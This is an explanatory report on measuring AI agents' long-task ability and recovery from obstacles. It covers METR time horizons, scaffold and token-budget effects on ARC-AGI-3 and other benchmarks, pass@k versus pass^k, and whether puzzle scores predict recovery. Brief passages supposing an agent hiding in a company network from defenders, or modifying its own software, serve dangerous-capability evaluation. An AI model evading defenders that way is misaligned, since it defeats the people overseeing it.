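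METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on public models' ability to help speed up AI research. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models are still improving exponentially on tasks whose answers software can check.

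Models did less well on the update's open-ended tasks, which call for judgment. Newsroom America describes two. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving, though. On test design, METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

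One likely reason for the gap is that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer at once than when success is vague or takes months to confirm. The same difference affects recovery during a task. An agent fixing a program can run it, see it crash and try something else, but an agent designing a test gets no error message when its idea is poor. It has to notice the problem without being told, as it does when a tool returns plausible but false data.

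A long time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore good evidence that an agent can sustain long work when it can check its own progress. It is weaker evidence of how the agent handles obstacles that produce no visible signs. The judgment tasks don't supply the missing evidence, because a model can design a useless test without having met any obstacle.

### How far can the hours be trusted?

Critics have questioned nearly every stage of the calculation. Most of their objections affect the number of hours more than its rate of growth, and none of the proposed corrections would distinguish avoiding obstacles from recovering from them.

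The human times are a weak point. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study, and METR excluded the failures when it calculated how long a task takes. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and accepts that treating the time spent on an abandoned attempt as a minimum for that task would increase the estimated task lengths.

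ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts every model's horizon together. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well. According to METR's January note, most of the longer tasks have estimated times instead of measured ones, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the measured speedup in progress in 2025.

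The estimates for the best models are also imprecise because so few tasks are hard enough to test them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis now matter more too. METR (2026) explained in a March note that correcting a modelling mistake lowered its estimated horizons for recent models by up to 20%. METR's general reply is that the slope of the long-run trend was always the important result, not any one model's horizon. That is reasonable for a forecaster, but such a wide interval is not much help to an evaluator deciding whether a particular agent is dangerous.

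Others object to the logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles, calls the curve a convenient form that doesn't show how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) argues that assuming a logistic curve almost guarantees the exponential trend. A commenter on that piece replies that many other curves fit the results and produce the same trend.

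Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis supports that answer but finds a different fault. They let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with its length, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. On all 12 of their measures, their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the kind of curve METR uses. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and their correction makes little difference to the strongest models. But they warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, which a standard logistic fit wouldn't reveal.

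In its January note, METR had already recommended a more flexible curve for people with enough tasks to fit one. METR kept the simple curve partly because it had too few tasks and partly to keep the method easy to understand.

Forecasts are less well supported than the past trend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models that matched the data equally well but gave very different forecasts. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that requiring the same success rate at every task length probably understates progress towards human-level performance. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an agent could match them on a very long task while succeeding well under half the time.

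Finally, a horizon applies only to the kind of task that produced it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required using a computer by sight, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. A short horizon can therefore reflect poor vision and be weak evidence about recovery.

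Everyday work seems to be harder for agents than METR's tasks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original set. Naam (2026) estimates this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the horizons Naam projects for the same models are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found internally and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam derived the projections from a general index of AI capabilities, not from METR's measurements.

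More frequent obstacles could explain a gap like this, but so could unclear instructions or impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as one objection to the comparison. Impossible tasks matter for adaptability because a correct decision to stop counts as a failure in a time-horizon measurement.

### What run logs would have to record

Testers could measure recovery on the long tasks they already have if they recorded what happened during each run. For every obstacle, a log would need to contain:

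- the step at which it arose, and whether the agent's current plan would have failed because of it
- whether the agent's own mistake caused it, or something that no agent could have avoided
- when the agent first received evidence of the problem, and when its actions first changed
- how it responded: by repeating the action, trying another route, asking for help or stopping
- whether it got past the obstacle, how many further steps that took, and whether the work was correct afterwards

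The scaffold has to log its own actions as well, including any failed requests that it resends automatically.

In 100 runs each of the original 50-step task, before anybody added obstacles, the careful and resilient agents would produce roughly these records:

| | Careful agent | Resilient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 61 | 61 |
| Obstacles met | 39 | 197 |
| Obstacles overcome | 0 | 158 |
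| Share of obstacles overcome | 0% | 80% |

The successful runs alone would be enough to tell the two agents apart, because the resilient agent would recover about twice in each of its runs and the careful agent not at all.

On long tasks, testers should count obstacles as well as runs. About 92 of the resilient agent's runs would meet at least one obstacle, and about 53 of those would succeed. Its recovery rate per run is therefore 57%, although it overcomes 80% of individual obstacles. The same agent would have an even lower rate per run on a longer task. Recovery rates per run are comparable only if the runs contained similar numbers of obstacles.

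The hardest part is deciding what counts as an obstacle. METR makes around 1,000 runs when it evaluates a model, and people already review the runs that software flags for possible cheating. Reviewers could also label obstacles in a random sample of runs. Language models could label the rest, but people would need to check a share of those labels, because the studies of broken tools found that models judge outcomes more reliably than they explain failures. Labellers also find a crash more easily than an untested false assumption, so the labels would probably overstate how often agents recover by missing obstacles that cause no visible error, which agents handle worst.

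Agents are also hard to compare because each meets different obstacles. An agent that chooses ambitious plans may meet harder obstacles than a cautious one, and only agents that complete the early steps reach the later ones. Testers can reduce this problem by saving the state of the task just before an obstacle and starting every agent from that point, with the same history. As in the rule-change tests, copies that continue without the obstacle would serve as controls. If the obstacle rarely occurs naturally, testers could add it.

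## How much do scaffolds, retries and budgets change the result?

Scaffolds, retries and budgets can change the result as much as switching models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. Extra attempts and larger budgets raise scores a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others.

A score therefore measures the combination of a model, a scaffold and a budget. In the records job, an agent could fail because the model never checks a date, because the scaffold has dropped an early error message from the conversation, or because the tokens run out at record 30,000. All three failures score zero, but only the first is clearly a failure to adapt.

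### One model, two scaffolds

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Besides the standard scaffold, which keeps only the model's own notes, it used one called the Provider Adapter. This preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. These are the scores and costs on the semi-private games:

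| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

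Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score with the standard scaffold, but with the adapter, effort changed the score by about three points at most. This is probably because the standard scaffold makes the model work out much of the game again before each move, so more reasoning helps each time. With the adapter, the model can build on what it has already worked out. Its scores are also so close to 100% that extra effort can't raise them much.

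Preserved reasoning can't explain the whole gain, though. With effort set to "none", the model should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Some of the gain probably comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. It is also unclear why "none" beat "low" with the standard scaffold. A model that can't reason privately may write more of its thinking in its notes, which are kept. The difference could also be partly chance, because each ARC Prize score comes from a single run.

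The adapter was cheaper at every level. On the games Astra solved with both scaffolds, it was about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

ARC Prize now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The standard scaffold shows how models compare with the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it.

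Readers can easily confuse scores obtained with different scaffolds. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol got that score with the standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same scaffold.

### How much can a scaffold add?

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the 25 public games show how far one model's results can range:

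| Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Official, with preserved reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema, a custom scaffold | 95.4% |

OpenAI, which ran the second test, found that the official scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol was losing its record of past moves as well as its reasoning. With both problems fixed, Sol used about one-sixth as many output tokens.

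Besides improving the model's memory, Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened, and plan with it (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Checking predictions lets an agent notice that its theory is wrong, so Schema supplies part of the adaptability that the test is meant to measure.

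Zeng and colleagues also reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better score. This rule raises scores even if the second run is no better on average. For example, an agent equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game would average 75 without the rule and 82.5 with it.

A scaffold can also contain so much human knowledge that the score is poor evidence of the agent's own ability. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a specialised scaffold, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same scaffold.

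Independent leaderboards also show large scaffold effects on more ordinary tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On a test of using websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Testing every model with either scaffold alone would have favoured one company's models.

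Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the same project's website, reports a later example from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. No model scored above 51.1% with the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 77.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, or 95.5% after people corrected grading errors, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

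Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's data and found that, for a given benchmark and cost, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. That result may not hold more widely, because the data cover few scaffolds and most of those appear on only one benchmark. But the result supports ranking whole agent systems instead of models, as *The Open Agent Leaderboard* does.

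Even the prompt matters, as the gains from ToolMaze's general warning about tool failures showed.

### One success or unbroken success?

Testers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt at a task, then over k attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

If an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts and a 13% chance of succeeding in all four. Researchers call these two measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to tests of code-writing models and pass^k to τ-bench, a customer-service test.

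The first measure suits a harm that needs only one success. An attacker looking for a flaw in software on their own computer can fail many times without anyone noticing. The second suits a harm that a single failure would stop. If an agent is hiding in a company's network and any failed move would alert the defenders, it has only a 13% chance of staying hidden through four moves that each have a 60% chance of success. Many harms fall in between. For example, an account may lock after three wrong passwords, and a defender can make the agent's job harder by lowering that limit.

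Both formulas apply to one task at a time, and testers should average the results across tasks only afterwards. Suppose that two agents each succeed in half of their runs. One always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest, while the other has a 50% chance on every task. Over four attempts, they score very differently:

| | Average success | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
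|---|---|---|---|
| Always or never succeeds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |

When there are few runs, putting the observed success rate into the formulas gives biased estimates. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the usual correction for pass@k, which is to take every possible set of k recorded runs and calculate the share that contain at least one success. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, 209 of the 210 possible sets of four runs contain at least one success (99.5%). By the same method, only 15 sets contain four successes (7%).

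Real agents show large gaps between the two measures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 10.9%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, which is moderately higher, but it succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks, more than four times Qwen's share.

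The choice of measure can also change which scaffold looks better. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models with two scaffolds on engineering simulations and found that the scaffolds' relative performance depended on both the model and the measure.

### What does a larger budget buy?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied this question in most detail. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. These are the average gains from the largest budget that testers typically use to the one in the study:

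| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (terminal tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

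The gains on the two software tests are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, even a 600-fold increase in budget made almost no difference, so that explanation doesn't apply there. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

Another reason extra tokens sometimes don't help may be that models keep repeating wrong answers. In one condition on SWE-Bench Pro, models learned after each submission whether it was correct. They eventually solved the task in 68.7% of runs, and only 0.3% of runs ended because the tokens ran out. The other 31% ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row, despite knowing it was wrong. This looks like blind retrying, and a larger budget would not have helped unless the model later tried something new. The scaffold stopped those runs automatically, so nobody knows how many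 would have recovered.

Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, compared with 9.3 when they didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates success, because it counts a run as successful if any submission was correct, although the model couldn't know which one. An attacker testing a password finds out whether it works, but an agent writing a research report usually doesn't get such feedback.

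Budgets matter especially for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which shortens an agent's measured time horizon. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

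The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A tester who keeps the budget small to make results comparable from year to year would underestimate progress.

Spending more tokens on reasoning before each action is a less reliable way to improve results. Kapoor and colleagues compared settings with more and less reasoning in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and more reasoning brought no improvement in 21. This is weak evidence about current models, because the models tested were from 2025 and the "high" setting for the Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

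### Adapting or starting again?

Another attempt is not the same as adapting. What matters is whether the agent remembers the failure and whether the world keeps its effects. In the records job, there are four possibilities after the agent has misfiled thousands of dates:

| | The database keeps the errors | The tester restores the database |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent remembers** | It has to repair the dates and continue | It starts again, knowing about the date change |
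| **The agent doesn't remember** | A fresh copy inherits the errors without an explanation | A fresh copy starts from the beginning |

Only the top-left case tests everything that adaptability requires. Pass@k measures the bottom-right case, which is why Li and colleagues restore the simulated business before each attempt. An agent can succeed in that case without adapting. For example, suppose an agent has a 40% chance of avoiding the date change by luck and never recovers when it encounters the change. Given four fresh attempts, it would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

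Extra tokens can go to one long run or to several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised average success from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Fresh attempts helped less on tasks where an agent has to build on its earlier work.

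Repeated attempts also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long run than with ten short ones. Newer models may be better at correcting themselves during a run, which would explain this result. But they also solve more tasks on the first attempt, which leaves fewer for the other nine attempts to solve.

Logs give more direct evidence of adapting within a run. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, almost every run, including the successful ones, had at least one failed tool call, so success usually required some recovery. Runs in which an agent fixed a mistake were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, though this may be partly because mistakes are easier to correct on easy tasks.

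Li and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of a model's failed attempts mainly involved problems with tools, such as not recovering from an error or a failed search, or carrying on as if an action had worked. The share was 97% for GPT-6 Astra. These labels describe what is visible in the log and don't prove what caused the failure. But they suggest that the strongest models still struggle to recover from problems on everyday tasks, despite Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

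### Best elicitation or common conditions?

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get the best performance out of a model, such as improving its scaffold. They disagree about how much of it to do.

The argument for testing models under the same conditions is that otherwise the results also depend on the skill of the engineers who set them up. For this reason, ARC Prize doesn't use custom scaffolds when it tests leading models itself, although it also verifies some systems built by outside developers. AISI uses a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its short cybersecurity tasks for a more practical reason. It says that without the limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate their time horizons, though it accepts that results under the limit understate what the models can do.

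OpenAI objects that the official scaffold doesn't match how it trains its models or runs them in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In those products, the models can build on their earlier reasoning, so a test that discards this reasoning puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its main point. The web test with Browser-Use and SeeAct also showed that a shared scaffold may not be neutral.

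Gundlach and colleagues suggest choosing the scaffold according to the purpose of the test. To predict how a model will perform in use, testers should run it with the scaffold people will use. To find the most it can do, they should try several scaffolds and take the best result. The second approach is safer when testing for dangerous autonomy, because someone who wants to cause harm can choose the scaffold too, and so might an agent that can modify its own software. A low score under common conditions would be falsely reassuring if the agent lacked only a better memory.

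If testers try many scaffolds and report the best score, that score is partly luck. They can reduce this problem by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the agent on another. They should also test the agent with the common scaffold, because the difference between the two scores shows how much the agent depends on the specialised one. An agent that recovers only with a specialised scaffold could become much less capable if a defender cut off its access to that software.

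### What should a report disclose?

ARC Prize already publishes its model settings and replays of ARC-AGI-3 runs, which let other people check how an agent reached its score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend stating every choice about the budget, feedback and resubmission. For a test of adaptability, a report should give at least:

- **The scaffold:** its version, prompts and tools, and whether it resends failed requests or checks the agent's work automatically.
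- **Memory:** what the agent keeps between actions and between attempts, including hidden reasoning, and what happens when the conversation gets too long.
- **Retries:** how many attempts and submissions the agent had, whether it learned that an answer was wrong, and whether the score is an average, a single run or the best of several. If there were repeated attempts, the report should give both pass@k and pass^k.
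- **Reset rights:** whether the agent or the tester could undo its actions, and how often they did.
- **The budget:** the limits on tokens, money, time and actions, what each run used, and how many runs ended because they reached a limit. Stated limits aren't enough. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but all 12 of the Astra runs in its table cost more.
- **Scores at several budgets:** success and recovery rates at, for example, 1, 10 and 50 million tokens. If the rates are still rising at the largest budget, the report should describe the last score as a minimum.

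## Do static abstraction scores predict recovery from obstacles?

No published study appears to compare models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 with how often they recover from obstacles. A model that fails nearly every puzzle will probably recover less often than one that solves nearly every puzzle, because most AI abilities have improved together. But puzzle scores are unlikely to predict which of today's leading models recovers best, since those models now score almost the same.

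### Why puzzles might predict recovery

Suppose the new service in the records job rejects 25/12/2024 and 13/01/2025, but accepts 11/12/2024 and files it as 12 November. The agent has to find the rule that explains these three examples, much as it would in an ARC puzzle. If it can't, it won't know how to convert the remaining dates.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), describes ARC-AGI puzzles as tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems with little prior knowledge and few examples. ARC-AGI-2 comes closer to real diagnosis than ARC-AGI-1 because its puzzles more often require several steps that build on each other and rules that apply differently depending on context.

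Two earlier findings support the case for a link between static abstraction scores and recovery. In LePine, Colquitt and Erez's experiment, cognitive ability mattered more to students' performance after the rules changed than before. When Singh and colleagues told agents what had changed in a task, the agents regained most of their lost performance, so working out the change was a large part of the difficulty.

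But the puzzles don't test whether an agent notices that something is wrong, which is the stage where a general warning helped agents so much on ToolMaze. ARC Prize, which organises the puzzles, makes a similar distinction in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, describing the first two versions of ARC-AGI as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a test of adapting on the fly.

### Most leading models now solve the puzzles

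ARC Prize (2025) reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. By late November 2026, the best score was 95.8%. These are some of the scores that ARC Prize lists:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% |
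| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September) | 94.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 1.9% |

Ten models tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so their scores on it can't predict any difference in how well they recover from obstacles. On ARC-AGI-2, the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%. That range is about eight puzzles in a set of 120, the number in ARC Prize's competition.

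A narrow range of scores weakens any prediction based on them. The standard formula is:

correlation in the narrow group = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation across all models, and u is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread across all models. ARC Prize lists ARC-AGI-2 scores for 38 models dated June to November 2026. The standard deviation is 24 points across all 38 models and 2.3 points across the ten tied models, so u is about 0.1. If ARC-AGI-2 scores had a correlation of 0.7 with recovery rates across all 38 models, the correlation among the ten would be only about 0.1.

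This estimate is rough because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter. ARC-AGI-2 could still be informative about smaller and cheaper models, whose scores remain widely spread.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model found the intended rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this with ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles built around 16 basic concepts such as "above and below". They asked three models to produce each grid and state the rule in words.

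In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

Sometimes such a rule happens to give the right answer. When the models received the grids as text and could run code, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. All three models are well over a year old.

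An odd rule doesn't always hurt recovery. If an agent converts the dates by a strange method that works for every remaining record, the customer won't mind. The rule becomes a problem if it fits the records the agent has checked but fails on later ones.

Puzzle scores can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it produced the right grid for 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%.

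Beger and colleagues also looked for signs that models had become too used to the ARC format. They replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the puzzles logically unchanged. GPT-5.2's score, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the digits, though strings of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process.

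To recover, an agent has to find a rule and then use it in several ways. In the records job, it has to recognise which dates the service has misfiled, repair them and work back to the originals. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested similar skills on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, five newer models had to write its rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a broken one, and find an input that would produce a given output.

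The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but completed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. Some drop is inevitable when a model has five chances to fail, so the change in ranking is more informative. MiniMax M2.5 solved more of the ordinary puzzles than Kimi K2.5 (72.9% against 63.4%), but completed all five extra tasks on fewer of them (20.6% against 38.6%).

The models also sometimes found a rule but failed to apply it. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its wrong answer agreed with that program only 21% of the time. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, so these results may understate their best performance.

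### How closely do benchmarks agree?

Without a direct study, the usual argument for puzzle scores is that models that do well on one AI benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks put the same models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73.

Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one passage and 15 in another. It also reports a median correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (such as two maths tests) and 0.68 for those in different categories, but later swaps the two figures. The first version is probably right, because it fits Epoch AI's statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them. A puzzle test and a recovery test would probably belong to different categories, so 0.68 is the better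 starting guess for their correlation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis, a method for finding a few weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first of these sums captured about half of the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

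The second component was weaker and only borderline significant. Models scored higher on it if they did well on agentic tests, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and lower if they did well on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which explains the title.

If this second component is real, two models with equal general capability could differ in how well they work as agents, and therefore in how well they recover from obstacles. An ARC score might not show this difference, because solving an ARC puzzle isn't agentic work. But there is little evidence for the second component. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the general component look stronger than it is.

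### How release date inflates the correlations

Two tests can correlate highly just because newer models do better on both. A model from 2025 does much better than one from 2019 at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank them in the same order. Epoch AI warns about this. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, so high correlations with other tests are likely.

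A partial correlation estimates what remains after removing the effect of date:

partial correlation = (r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between the two tests, and a and b are their correlations with release date. Suppose that r is 0.73 and that a and b are both 0.8:

(0.73 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36 = 0.25

The seemingly strong relationship is now weak. If each test's correlation with date were only 0.5, the result would be 0.64, so it is important to measure those correlations rather than assume them.

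A correlation near 0.8 is realistic. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each test's scores, or correlations of about 0.69 to 0.85.

However, much of the agreement between Krakauer's five tests remained after Krakauer removed the trend over time. A single component captured 77% of the variance, down from 90%, and the average correlation between tests was 0.71. Krakauer compares this with an earlier average of 0.82, but that figure seems to come from a different set of eight tests. For these five, a 90% component implies an average of about 0.88 before the correction. A correlation that high can remain substantial after the correction, but one of 0.73 may not.

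This is good evidence that models have some shared ability that their newness alone doesn't explain. It is weaker evidence about recovery, because none of the five tests involves an agent. The tests also don't include the ARC puzzles, and the "ARC" in Krakauer's larger set appears to be an older collection of science questions. A second component seemed to emerge among the newest models, but there were only four of them, and Krakauer could not confirm it statistically.

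An evaluator could also use release date, which is easy to look up, to predict recovery. If adding a puzzle score doesn't improve that forecast, the score has no incremental validity, however strongly it correlates with recovery.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. With ten models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.93, so the true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. With 50 models, the interval would be about 0.57 to 0.84. Most of the studies of broken tools tested fewer than ten models.

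### The nearest available comparisons

In ARC Prize's results, 19 models have scores on both the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, and the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.89. Release date can't explain this correlation, because the models came out within about four months of each other, and removing the effect of date only lowers the figure to 0.88.

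This is the best evidence that puzzle scores predict recovery, but the two tests come from the same organisation and both use coloured grids. The 19 models also range from small and cheap to the most capable available, so differences in general capability could explain the result.

Models with similar puzzle scores can also perform very differently in the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% and 97.5%. Some of that gap may come from the scaffold, since ARC Prize found that it made a large difference for GPT-6 Astra.

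There is much less data on recovery itself. Researchers who break tools usually report detection, recovery or success under faults, as the comparison of such studies in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* shows. They don't usually give the same models puzzles to solve. Scores on the ARC-AGI-2 test of Chollet and colleagues are readily available for only three of the exact models that Zhu and colleagues tested on ToolMaze:

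| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ToolMaze success under faults, unwarned | ToolMaze success under faults, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 26.4% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 42.0% |

The models' order on obstacle recovery matches their order on the puzzles when the agents had no warning, but not when they did. Two unrelated tests would put three models in the same order one time in six, so calculating a correlation would be pointless.

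In ToolMaze, a model that completes more tasks without faults can still have a lower recovery rate when faults occur. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed almost twice as many tasks without faults as Qwen3.5-35B, a much smaller model. With faults and no warning, Claude's average recovery rate across the four kinds of fault was about 25%, slightly below Qwen's 29%. With the warning, Claude's rate rose to 47% and Qwen's to 32%.

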